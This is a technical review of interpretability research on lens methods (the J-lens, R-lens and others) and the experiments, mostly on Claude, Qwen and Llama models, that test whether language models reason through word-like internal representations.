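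The J-lens needs little data. Ten prompts were enough for it to beat both other lenses on Claude, and the review describes a successful replication with 25 prompts on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Model size may matter more than the number of prompts. An independent reproduction called *JLence* prompted Gemma 2 9B for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 of 42, with "France" close behind, while the logit lens didn't rank "Paris" first until layer 31. On the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the J-lens also found "Paris" early, but the logit lens matched or beat it at predicting the next token in the middle layers.

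*J-Lens*, a LessWrong post, describes a failed replication on GPT-2 small. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, and the correct answer reached single-digit ranks only at the last of them. Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference. Ranking the correct answer favours the logit lens, but according to the post, the J-lens also did worse on a task that should have suited it. Its advantage over the logit lens is therefore well supported for large models but doubtful for very small ones.

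### What a high rank means

The top-ranked token is the one whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation. With the J-lens, this is the token that the activation would do most to make the model output, on average across many contexts. The lens's probabilities are not the model's probabilities of outputting each word.

Some token always ranks first, even if the activation contains nothing a word could describe. A top-ten rank among 128,000 tokens is impressive if the word and position were chosen in advance, but less so if it turned up in a search of many lists. A prompt of 50 tokens read at 25 layers produces 1,250 lists. If those lists were random, any given word would have almost a one in ten chance of appearing in the top ten of at least one.

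A token's high rank, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model uses the information. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a tool for teaching these methods to beginners, explains that later layers may overwrite a token at the top of the logit lens at layer 10, and that information the model does rely on may never reach the top. The J-lens comes closer to measuring use because it is built from causal effects, but these are average effects, so a highly ranked concept may not matter on a particular prompt.

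A low rank is weak evidence that a concept is absent. The concept's name might take several tokens, or the average Jacobian might be a bad approximation for it. According to the review, the J-lens is likely to produce both false alarms and misses, and is better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Even in the middle layers, where the readouts are usually sensible, Gurnee and colleagues found positions whose top tokens they couldn't interpret, and they don't know whether those tokens were noise or content they failed to recognise.

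### The unreadable early layers

In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. No small group of tokens stands out, and the token directions are concentrated in a small part of the residual stream. Either these layers contain nothing that words could describe, or they contain something describable that the J-lens can't recover. The second explanation is plausible because an early layer's J has to summarise more of the network in a single matrix than a later layer's J does.

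One experiment suggests that a real change occurs about a third of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". Without using any lens, they measured how close each activation was to those for the two unmixed names. In early layers, the activation shifted roughly in proportion to the blend. From about layer 38 on the 100-point scale, it was close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The model therefore seems to settle on an interpretation at about the depth where the J-lens becomes readable, though earlier layers could still contain word-like information.

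In *R-lens*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) keep the J-lens formula but change how the software computes J, using rules from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. A derivative describes how the output responds to a small change, but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation. The rules are meant to address this mismatch.

In many models, the feed-forward parts multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. If both numbers equal x, the output is x² and its derivative is 2x. Multiplying that derivative by x gives 2x², twice the true output, so the R-lens halves the derivative at such products. The rescaling steps need a different correction. Doubling an activation doesn't change its rescaled version, so the derivative in the activation's own direction is zero. Multiplying the derivative by the activation therefore gives zero, even though the output isn't zero. The R-lens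 fixes this by treating the scale factor as a constant. A third rule does something similar for the non-linear function inside the feed-forward parts. These rules change only how the derivatives are calculated, not how the model runs.

The R-lens and J-lens often give very different results in early layers. Given "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't show it until layer 14. On the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens ranks "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never shows it at that position. Across five types of prompt, the R-lens put the expected concept in its top ten more often than the J-lens on every model except the smallest in each of the two architectures tested. The gap grew with model size.

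The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward parts. That gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried several sets of rules for this model and kept the one that gave the best readouts, according to the notes on the released lenses, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. The notes also say that each released R-lens has a matching J-lens fitted to the same 25 prompts, so a difference in data doesn't explain the results.

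Blank and colleagues also removed the directions for the intermediate concepts in 30 two-step questions. On nearly all models, removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing J-lens or logit-lens directions. The same was true when they edited only the first half of the layers, except on the two smaller mixture-of-experts models. They conclude that early layers clearly do contain readable information. The ablations support this conclusion, at least for larger models. But many early readouts are just the current word or a close relative, such as "fifth" on the word "fourth", and "Japan" on "sushi" could be an automatic association. Early layers can contain word-like information without using it for much reasoning.

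Gong and colleagues measured the gain on a different task, naming concepts that span several tokens. Their method uses a lens to suggest first tokens, asks the model to complete them, and ranks the resulting phrases. Replacing the J-lens with the R-lens raised the average share of concepts ranked in the top ten from 36.6% to 54.5% across five open models, with gains of 15 to 24 percentage points. They read only middle layers, so the benefit isn't confined to early ones. When they supplied the correct phrase and tested only the ranking, the R-lens did better on two models, worse on two and about the same on one, so most of the improvement seems to have come from better first-token suggestions.

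Later work extends the J-lens to models that process images. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes an L-Lens, which gives image, text and formatting tokens equal weight in the average, and a V-Lens, which traces effects back to patches of the image.

### The same activation in English and Chinese

The J-lens and the tuned lens both depend on the text used to fit them, and changing its language matters a great deal. Within one kind of text, the exact selection has little effect. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they left out the first few tokens of each sequence, or positions before punctuation.

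*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted one J-lens on English web text and another on Chinese, and applied both to the same activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave "伦敦" (London). On Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses had different top tokens for 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on separate samples of the same language disagreed on only 1% to 10%. On Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed about as much when fitted on three times as much text.

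The English and Chinese lenses disagree partly because their top tokens can be different words for the same content. He et al. split each token's row of the unembedding matrix into features that several tokens share, so that "London" and "伦敦" can have a feature in common. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the two lenses had different top tokens on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to the top score on 75%. At layer 21, the same feature contributed most on only 26% of prompts, so different top tokens don't always express the same content.

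On 39 of the 80 prompts that He and colleagues gave to Qwen, the English lens produced mostly Latin script and the Chinese lens mostly Chinese characters, from identical activations. For those prompts, the language of the readout reflects the text the researchers fitted the lens on, and can't show which language, if any, the model was using. This weakens a common use of lenses, as when Gurnee and colleagues treated English tokens in the readout of a Chinese prompt as a sign that the model was working in English.

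## The evidence that models reason in word-like representations

Since two lenses can give words in different languages for the same activation, a readable word doesn't by itself show that a model reasons with it. The case for claim C, that the concepts a model reasons with silently lie in directions tied to words, also needs experiments that change the activations. It has three premises:

1. When a task requires an intermediate result that the model never writes, the word for that result appears in the readout.
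2. Changing the word's direction in the activations changes the answer to match.
3. Most of a concept's effect on the answer comes from the part of its representation that a few token directions can express.

The third premise matters because the first two could hold even if words had a minor role. A model might represent "spider" partly along the direction for the word and partly in some other format, and use mostly the second part in its reasoning. Most of the evidence for all three premises comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and attempts to repeat its experiments on open models have had mixed results.

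### Intermediate results in the readout

In the spider prompt, the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. The prompt mentions webs, so "spider" might appear by association even if the model didn't need it. Arithmetic is a stricter test because the intermediate results have to appear in a particular order.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. The obvious steps are 4 + 17 = 21, 21 × 2 = 42 and 42 + 7 = 49. None of the three results ranks high in the first third of the network. They then rise together, perhaps because the lens at first detects only that the model is processing numbers of about this size. They separate around layer 71 on the 100-point scale. The number 21 reaches the top of the ranking first, 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 gets there only in the final layers.

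The researchers checked this order without using the lens. They averaged the activations over many prompts in which the first sum had another value, subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to the activation at a single layer. Around layer 71, this changed the answer to the one the other value implied. At earlier or later layers, it had no effect. The same kind of edit worked for 42 around layer 79 and for 49 only in the last few layers. These averages don't involve token directions, so the order is unlikely to be a product of the lens.

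Intermediate results can also appear when they have nothing to do with the model's output. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently computing 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven" in later layers, before switching to the rest of the word in the last layers. When the prompt didn't mention a side task, the concepts that such tests looked for almost never reached the top of the readout.

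If models need these intermediates, they should answer wrongly when one is missing. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Qwen3.6-27B and two smaller looped models: Huginn, the Maryland model whose middle four layers repeat, and Ouro, which runs all 48 of its layers four times. Asked what currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Ouro correctly named the Italian lira. "Italy" took up more of its readout with each loop, while the wrong answer, "euro", peaked in the second loop and then declined. Huginn answered "euro", and words for Italy hardly appeared at any depth. This fits premise 1's prediction, but it is only one question.

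On the same arithmetic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order, but the result may not extend beyond Anthropic's models. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the arithmetic test failed on Qwen 3.6 27B, as the poetry test did, possibly for the same reasons. Premise 1 has stronger support for reasoning about facts, where several groups have found intermediate steps in open models that the models didn't write out.

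### Swapping the intermediate

To replace "spider" with "ant", Gurnee and colleagues first work out how much of each direction the activation contains. The two directions overlap, so they solve for both amounts together instead of taking two separate dot products. If the amounts are a for "spider" and b for "ant", the edited activation is

h + (b − a) × direction(spider) + (a − b) × direction(ant)

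which exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything perpendicular to both directions as it was. They make this edit at every position in the text.

They tested swaps on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. A swap succeeded if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's most probable next token. Swaps succeeded on 54% of prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Damage to the model alone does not explain these rates well, because there is no reason to expect it to produce the specific answer the replacement implies, such as an ant's number of legs when the replacement is "ant".

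A better alternative explanation is that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", and the direction for "ant" some of the direction for "6". Swapping them would then change the answer without any later layer computing how many legs an ant has. To test this, the researchers swapped either the intermediates or the answers over different ranges of layers. If the intermediate swap worked only because the directions contained part of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. On Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier (the median over successful trials), which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

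The reviewer considers a similar worry, that a model might never represent the intermediate step separately. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", it could get a general "Frenchness" from champagne and combine that with "capital city" to reach Paris. The directions for "France" and "Paris" would then both contain Frenchness, and swapping either should work about equally well. On Claude, swapping the intermediate worked much better than swapping the answer in the middle layers, which counts against this idea. But in the reviewer's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate. The reviewer suspects that the questions Qwen could handle were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris, which may share a component such as Frenchness.

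Wang and Reid's swaps succeeded on 47 of 90 two-step prompts with the same Qwen model, close to the rate for Haiku. This confirms that the swaps work outside Anthropic's models, but a success rate alone is consistent with either explanation.

The Frenchness explanation doesn't work for tasks whose answers have no general connection with the intermediate concept. One of Anthropic's prompts gives a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and states that the last outcome made the model happy or sad. The model must then repeat its choice or switch. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens shows words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these between the versions reversed the model's choice in both. "Switch" has no special link to the letter B outside this prompt, so a later step must have combined it with the record of past choices.

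The arithmetic prompt gives even clearer evidence. On Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the top answer, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Because the same direction for 63 led to two different answers, the later layers must have continued the calculation from whichever step the researchers changed. The readout also showed "doubled", and replacing that with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, or 21 × 3 + 7. However, swapping the original 4 or 17 for another number had essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition in some other form and produce a word-like result only at the end.

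Similar edits work in models that process images. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* tested 40 questions that each show a country's flag and ask for a fact about that country's capital. Changing the word-like components for the country could redirect the final answer, and also changing those for the capital gave better control over it. The edits excluded tokens for the final answer, so they are less likely to have worked by inserting the answer directly.

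### Why swaps fail

Even on the larger Claude models, 30% of the two-step swaps failed. In a related test that used one concept in many questions, Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps failed mostly where the original token direction was weak, and that swaps of number words never worked at normal strength. The model may represent some concepts with directions that match no single token, or it may do some calculations without word-like representations. A defender of C could account for the first possibility by allowing phrases as well as single tokens, but the second would be an exception to C.

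Some failures may come from the edit itself. According to the review, the J-lens only estimates each concept's direction, and the errors matter more for editing than for reading. Removing an imperfect direction leaves part of the concept behind, and a stronger edit also adds more of the error. Other failures occur because the model can't do the task. Before any edit, Qwen answered only 57 of Wang and Reid's 90 prompts correctly. Huginn answered 25, and just 5 swaps succeeded on it.

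A model can also restore what an edit removed. When Wang and Reid removed the relevant concept's direction from Ouro during only the second loop, all 42 answers it had got right stayed right. Removing the direction during all the remaining loops changed 29% of them. The later loops seem to compute the concept again from the prompt, so an edit that has no effect doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the concept.

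Successful swaps also need controls, because in smaller models a swap can give the expected answer even when the direction is much less specific than its label. In *JLence*, the independent reproduction on small models, replacing "France" with "China" in Gemma 2 9B changed the model's answer for the capital from Paris to Beijing. The same edit also changed its answer for the capital of Germany to Beijing, with a probability of 0.72. The researcher concluded that the edit amounted to replacing any European country with China. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the edit did not change the answer for Germany.

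### Splitting a concept into two parts

The swaps show that token directions affect reasoning, but other directions could affect it as much or more. To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of concepts without the J-lens, split each into a word-like part and a remainder, and swapped the parts separately.

They did this first for the intermediates in 90 two-step prompts. For an intermediate such as China, they averaged the activations over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. The resulting probe should contain whatever those prompts have in common, in any format. Its J-space component, built from up to 25 token directions, typically explained 10–15% of its variance.

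The second experiment used verbal reports. The model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped the chosen item for another from the same category that wasn't among the model's ten most likely answers. They represented each concept by the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept, minus the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component used up to 16 token directions and held a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

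| | Two-step questions | Verbal report |
|---|---|---|
| J-space share of the variance | 10–15% | 6–7% |
| Swapping plain token directions | 60% | 88% |
| Swapping the J-space component | 61% | 59% |
| Swapping the remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Swapping the remainder with re-entry blocked | 6% | 0% |

The success rates in the two columns are not directly comparable, because a two-step swap counted as a success only if the new answer became the most probable, while a report swap counted if the new item reached the top five.

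In the two-step experiment, the small part was more than twice as effective as the large remainder. The remainder's 28% success rate may still overstate its direct effect, because later layers could use it to compute the new concept and then write that concept into the J-space, where the rest of the computation would use it. When the researchers blocked this route by holding the amounts of the relevant token directions at their values from an unedited run, the success rate fell to 6%.

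The 6% figure shows that the remainder can rarely override the word-like part, but not that it would do nothing on its own. Holding the token directions at their original values blocks the new concept but also preserves a word-like representation of the original intermediate in every layer where the block applies. The comparison of 61% with 28% is fairer, since each of those swaps leaves the other part of the original concept in place at the point of the edit.

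The verbal-report result is weaker evidence for C than the two-step questions, though it looks more dramatic. The J-lens finds directions by their effect on what the model says, so those directions should do well on a task that involves only naming something. This is less of a problem for the two-step questions, because the model never says the intermediate answer.

### How 6% of a vector can matter most

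Variance is proportional to the square of length. If a concept vector has length 1 and its J-space component holds 6.5% of its variance, the component has length √0.065, or about 0.25. The remainder, at a right angle to it, has length √0.935, or about 0.97. The effective J-space component is therefore much shorter than the remainder, but it is still about a quarter as long as the whole vector, which makes the result less surprising than "6%" suggests.

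In the verbal-report experiment, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every edit to the same size. This allows a fair comparison between directions, but it enlarges the J-space component nearly four times relative to the remainder. The 59% and 5% therefore measure how sensitive the model is to an edit of a given size in each direction, not how much each part contributes at its natural size. Without the enlargement, the J-space component would presumably have succeeded less often. The paper mentions rescaling only for the report experiments, so the two-step result is probably the better guide to what the parts do in normal operation.

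A short component can still contribute more if later layers respond to it strongly. Each later layer multiplies the activation by its own weights, so a component's effect depends on both its length and how well it lines up with those weights. The researchers measured this for feed-forward parts by feeding in vectors of length 1 and comparing the size of the outputs. In the middle layers, J-lens directions produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. The directions that individual neurons write to produced outputs no larger than random directions did.

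If those figures applied to the concept vector above, the J-space component would contribute about 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and the remainder about 0.97 × 1 = 0.97. The J-space component, though shorter, would have more than twice the effect even without rescaling. This calculation is rough because the measurements used isolated directions instead of full activations, and a large output isn't necessarily a useful one. But it shows that a component can account for a small share of the variance and a large share of the effect.

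The J-space also holds only a small share of the activation, at most 10% in Claude. Wang and Reid used up to 50 token directions at a time and explained an average of 4.3% of the variance in Qwen3.6-27B, 10.2% in Huginn and 21.5% in Ouro. They didn't repeat the split between the J-space component and the remainder, so the main evidence for premise 3 still comes from Claude alone.

### Reporting an injected concept

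The verbal-report swaps replace something the model was already about to say. A harder test is whether it can report a concept unrelated to its task. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They started its answer with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name the thought. Without any injection, its most likely answer was "elephant", which had already appeared in the J-lens readout at a comma in the prompt.

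The researchers then added a single token direction to the activations throughout the user's message. Claude named the injected concept in most trials. After an injection of "lightning", for example, it wrote "lightning" at the point in its answer where it had to name the thought, but the injection didn't make it write the word elsewhere. The answer began with a claim of detection, so the experiment shows that Claude can name an injected concept, but not that it can detect an injection.

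The researchers repeated the test with each of the two parts of the concept vectors, at a range of strengths. The J-space component produced correct reports nearly as often as a plain token direction. The remainder produced few, even at several times the strength, which partly answers the worry about rescaling.

Attention has to carry an injected concept from the user's message to the answer, so the researchers looked for attention heads that amplify J-lens directions and copy them faithfully between positions. Switching off the 1% of middle-layer heads that did this best cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, but changed the model's ordinary next-token prediction at only 5% of positions. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers didn't lower the rate of correct reports.

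Not all other models have this ability. Wang and Reid ran both kinds of report experiment on their three models. When they replaced an item the model had already chosen, the new item reached the top five on 69% of trials for Qwen, 80% for Ouro and 98% for Huginn. The review found only a weak effect on the same Qwen model. When Wang and Reid injected an unrelated concept, Ouro gave it as its top answer 31% of the time. Huginn never ranked any of the 97 concepts in its top 100, at any injection strength, and Qwen never ranked one higher than 173rd.

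Wang and Reid suggest that the difference comes from training. Ouro's developers applied the unembedding matrix at the end of every loop and trained the model to predict the next token each time, which might make it better at turning new content into words. But Wang and Reid tested only one model of each design, and the designs differ in many other ways. Their explanation also doesn't account for Claude, which reported injected concepts even though they describe it as a standard transformer. So replacing existing concepts seems to work in many models, while reports of injected ones depend on something that nobody has yet identified.

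### Removing the word-like part

If models rely on word-like representations to reason, removing those representations should damage reasoning more than other abilities. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, over a narrow, medium or wide range of layers. They left in place the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would disrupt reasoning and not just stop the model from saying the answer.

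The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from almost perfect to near zero. On ordinary text, most of the model's predictions stayed the same. Those that changed tended to depend on something the model had to infer from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In those cases, the ablated model still wrote plausible but more generic continuations.

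The researchers then ran the ablation on Sonnet 4.5 across fourteen tasks, with the smaller Haiku 4.5 as a reference:

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even at its heaviest | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar |
| Well below the intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, analogies, trivia, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summarising, writing sonnets |
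| Much worse without written steps | School maths problems (GSM8k), answered directly or with written steps |

The maths comparison is the most informative, because the questions are the same in both versions. The researchers' explanation is that a model that writes out its steps can keep intermediate results in the text, so it has less need to hold them in the J-space. This fits the argument that written reasoning helps models solve hard problems. However, answering directly is also harder, and any kind of damage might reduce a model's performance more when it is near the limit of its ability.

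The other results fit C less well. Trivia questions and many exam questions both require recalling a single fact, but of the two, the ablation lowered performance only on trivia. This may be because exam questions list the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to produce one itself. The ablation spared only candidates for the next token, so in translation, summaries and sonnets it may also have removed words the model was planning to write later. Some of the drop in performance on these tasks could therefore come from disrupted writing rather than disrupted reasoning. That explanation is less convincing for two-step questions and analogies, which have short answers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will require the J-space.

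Attempts to repeat the ablation on open models have had very different results. On Gemma 2 9B, *JLence* found that removing the main J-lens directions lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, while removing random directions lowered it by 31.8%. The random ablation damaged simpler abilities more than the targeted one did. This was a cruder test, because it removed the same 40 directions from every activation instead of the most active ones at each position. However, a version on smaller Qwen models that chose directions separately for each input also failed to show selective damage to reasoning.

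Wang and Reid removed the ten token directions that best reconstructed each activation and counted how many previously correct answers survived. None survived on Ouro, 4% on Huginn and 64% on Qwen, compared with 87% to 97% when they removed the directions of ten random tokens. Some of this loss may come from removing the answer itself, since removing only the answer's direction left 19% of answers correct on Ouro, none on Huginn and 53% on Qwen. Token directions also explained more of the activation variance in the models that lost the most answers, with 21.5% in Ouro and 4.3% in Qwen. Qwen may therefore have kept most of its answers because it reasons less in word-like representations, or because the J-lens captures less of the representations it uses.

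## How concepts and tokens fail to match

The J-lens may miss part of what a model like Qwen uses because it has one direction per token, and a model's concepts need not match its tokens. Tokens belong to a tokeniser, words to a language, and concepts to the model. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) write concepts in capitals to distinguish them from words. The English word for CAT is "cat", and German words for it include "Katze" and "Kater". SHOP has at least three French words, "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique".

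In the simplest version of claim C, every concept has its own token direction. The mismatches between concepts and tokens rule that version out, but some of them weaken C more than others.

### Many tokens, one word

Llama-2-7B's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). None of the pieces means north or east. The same tokeniser splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. Models still handle such words well, so they must combine the pieces somewhere, a process researchers call detokenisation.

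Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether Llama-2-7B's activations distinguish real words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping each in its usual position, so "ing" still came at the end. A simple classifier then judged whether each item was a real word by comparing the activation at its last token with the four nearest labelled examples. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first layers but reached 89% at layer 13 of 32. At the second-to-last token, accuracy was only 61%, so the classifier was mostly detecting complete words and not just tokens that often occur together.

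To test whether the activation also identifies the word, they artificially split single-token words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They compared the activation at the last piece with every row of the embedding matrix, because they were looking for the current word and not the next one. At layer 15, the original word was the best match more than 80% of the time. When they introduced typos instead, the correctly spelled word was the best match about 40% of the time.

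Real multi-token words have no row to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues copied the activation at the word's last token into the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", in place of X. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input in training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's activation worked.

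Models seem to assemble a word from its tokens in two steps. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a two-token word attends strongly to the first piece, more than a single-token word attends to the tokens before it. That attention then drops by up to 90%. Next, the feed-forward parts add a vector for the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues tested this second step on words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", by removing the feed-forward outputs that matched the full word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs made almost no difference. Removing the matching outputs also made the model worse at using the word. When they split country names in two and asked for the capital, accuracy fell from 88% to 41%, compared with a fall to 74% after random removals.

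Feucht and colleagues found a side effect of this process, which they call token erasure. They trained linear probes on two Llama models to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single activation. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for both "Wars" and "Star" fell rapidly in the early layers. The same happened at the end of multi-token words, but not at other tokens. They suggest that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens as it builds a representation of the whole name or word.

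Erasure is compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the model could write out all of a word's pieces from one activation at similar depths. The activation doesn't have to store the pieces in a form that a linear probe can find. If it identifies the word, the model can produce the pieces from that, much as a person can spell a word they have only heard.

Feucht and colleagues then used erasure to search for the units a model assembles. For a given sequence of tokens, they measured how far the probes' probability for each correct token dropped between layers 1 and 9, and calculated

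score = (drops for tokens inside the sequence − drops for tokens just before it) ÷ number of drops measured

All the probes read activations inside the sequence. The subtraction prevents fragments from scoring well. For example, in "Calgary", which is split into the tokens "Cal", "g" and "ary", the activation at "g" loses information about "Cal", which lowers the score of the fragment "g" + "ary".

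A score based on token erasure recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B and 900 for Llama-3-8B from 500 Wikipedia articles. Multi-token words and names made up about 45% of the Llama 2 list but only 5% of the Llama 3 list, which had more long phrases and pieces of code. Llama 3's vocabulary is four times larger, so it splits fewer ordinary words into several tokens. Both lists missed at least 98% of the multi-token words in the articles, so the score is a poor way to list a model's words, even though the erasure itself is clear.

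Kaplan and colleagues use the term "inner lexicon" for the set of words a model can assemble. They describe it as "soft" because a model may build one word from several vectors and retrieve it at more than one layer. They also turned some of its entries into ordinary tokens by mapping the assembled vectors into new rows of the embedding and unembedding matrices and training only a small adjustment to those rows. On Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original. Across three sets of text, the new tokens shortened the input by 10.5% to 14.5%.

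The model may represent "northeastern" as definitely as it represents "spider", but a lens has no row for "northeastern" and can show only a piece of the word or other words with related meanings. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the example of "prompt injection", which the J-lens shows as "prompt" and "injection", so the reader has to notice that they belong together. Recovering the full name takes an extra step, such as Gong and colleagues' method of completing first tokens into phrases. This mismatch is more a problem for the lens than for claim C, which can still hold if the model's vocabulary includes the words it assembles from tokens.

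### One token, several meanings

The reverse problem arises with a word like "bug", which can mean an insect or a software fault. Both senses share one row of the unembedding matrix, so they also share one J-lens direction at each layer.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the first for insects and the second for software faults, and the row for "bug" is (1, 1). An article about beetles might produce the activation (2, 0), and an error report might produce (0, 2). The two activations are at right angles, but "bug" scores 2 on both.

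The Sparse Readout Prism, the method He and colleagues used to compare "London" with "伦敦", can separate the senses. With each row split into shared features, a token's score becomes

score = offset + sum over features of (amount in the token's row × dot product of feature and activation) + remainder

The amounts in the row are fixed, but the dot products change with the context. Given "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 points above "insect". The features that contribute most to this gap concern software defects. In a sentence about insects, insect-related features contribute more to the score of "bug".

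He and colleagues tested this on a standard set of sentences containing ambiguous words, each labelled with the intended sense. They used training sentences to choose the eight features that best distinguished each sense, then assigned each new sentence to the sense whose eight features added most to the word's score. Accuracy, averaged with equal weight for each sense, was 90% on Qwen3.5-2B, 92% on Qwen3.5-9B and 80% on a Llama-based model. When they chose the features using shuffled sense labels, accuracy was about 41%. A classifier that used the whole activation reached between 92% and 97%, so eight features per sense captured most of the available information about word sense.

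The activation therefore contains the sense, but the word's total score doesn't show it. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses these particular features, and the features depend partly on the training run. When two runs grouped the same tokens together, a third run found only 72% to 75% of those tokens.

The ambiguity is often harmless for someone reading a lens, because "bug" next to "crash" and "code" is clear enough. It may be a bigger problem for swaps, because adding the "bug" direction to an activation adds whatever mixture of senses that direction contains. This could be one reason some swaps fail.

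### Does the model work in English?

Translations of a word have different tokens but may share a concept. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examines which language appears in the middle layers of Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

One of their tasks gave the model four French words with Chinese translations, followed by "fleur", to be translated as "花" (flower). They chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so the logit lens could show either version. In the largest model, neither version had noticeable probability in the first 40 of 80 layers. The English word was more probable from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. A sentence-completion task gave a similar pattern.

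It would be natural to conclude that the model finds the answer in English and then translates it. Wendler and colleagues instead propose that it works with concepts that happen to lie closer to English words. A small example shows how that could produce the same readout. Let the first number in an activation stand for the concept FLOWER, the second for "answer in Chinese" and the third for other information about the context. Suppose the unembedding rows are

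"flower" = (0.9, −0.4, 0) and "花" = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

A middle-layer activation of (1, 0, 3) scores 0.9 for "flower" and 0.6 for "花", so the lens shows the English word, although nothing in the activation represents English. Later layers change the activation to (1, 1, 0), which scores 0.5 for "flower" and 1.4 for "花", so the lens then shows the Chinese word.

The third number affects neither score, and real activations seem to contain a lot of information like this. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely activations align with the rows of the unembedding matrix overall, relative to how closely those rows align with one another. The figure stayed at about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as the Chinese word replaced the English one in the readout. If the model had first prepared the English word as if to output it, we would expect a similar rise when that word appeared, but there was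 none.

The tokeniser may also favour English. When the task was only to repeat a word, English led less clearly, and for Chinese words, English and Chinese rose together. All the Chinese words in the study were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. The detour through English seemed weaker when the language had its own whole-word tokens.

Dumas and colleagues tested whether the concept and the language can be changed separately inside a model. They gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, one asking it to translate the German word for book into Italian and the other to translate the French word for lemon into Chinese. They then copied the activation at the last position of the first prompt into the same layer of the second. With activations from layers 0 to 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. With activations from layers 12 to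 16, it gave the Italian word for lemon ("limone"), and with those from later layers, it gave the Italian word for book ("libro"). The output language apparently reaches the last position several layers before the concept does.

To change only the concept, they replaced the activations at the word to be translated, instead of at the end of the prompt, from a chosen layer onwards. If they started by about layer 15, the model gave the Chinese word for book.

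Next, they averaged the activations for one concept over five prompts with different input and output languages. If an activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is

concept + average of the language parts

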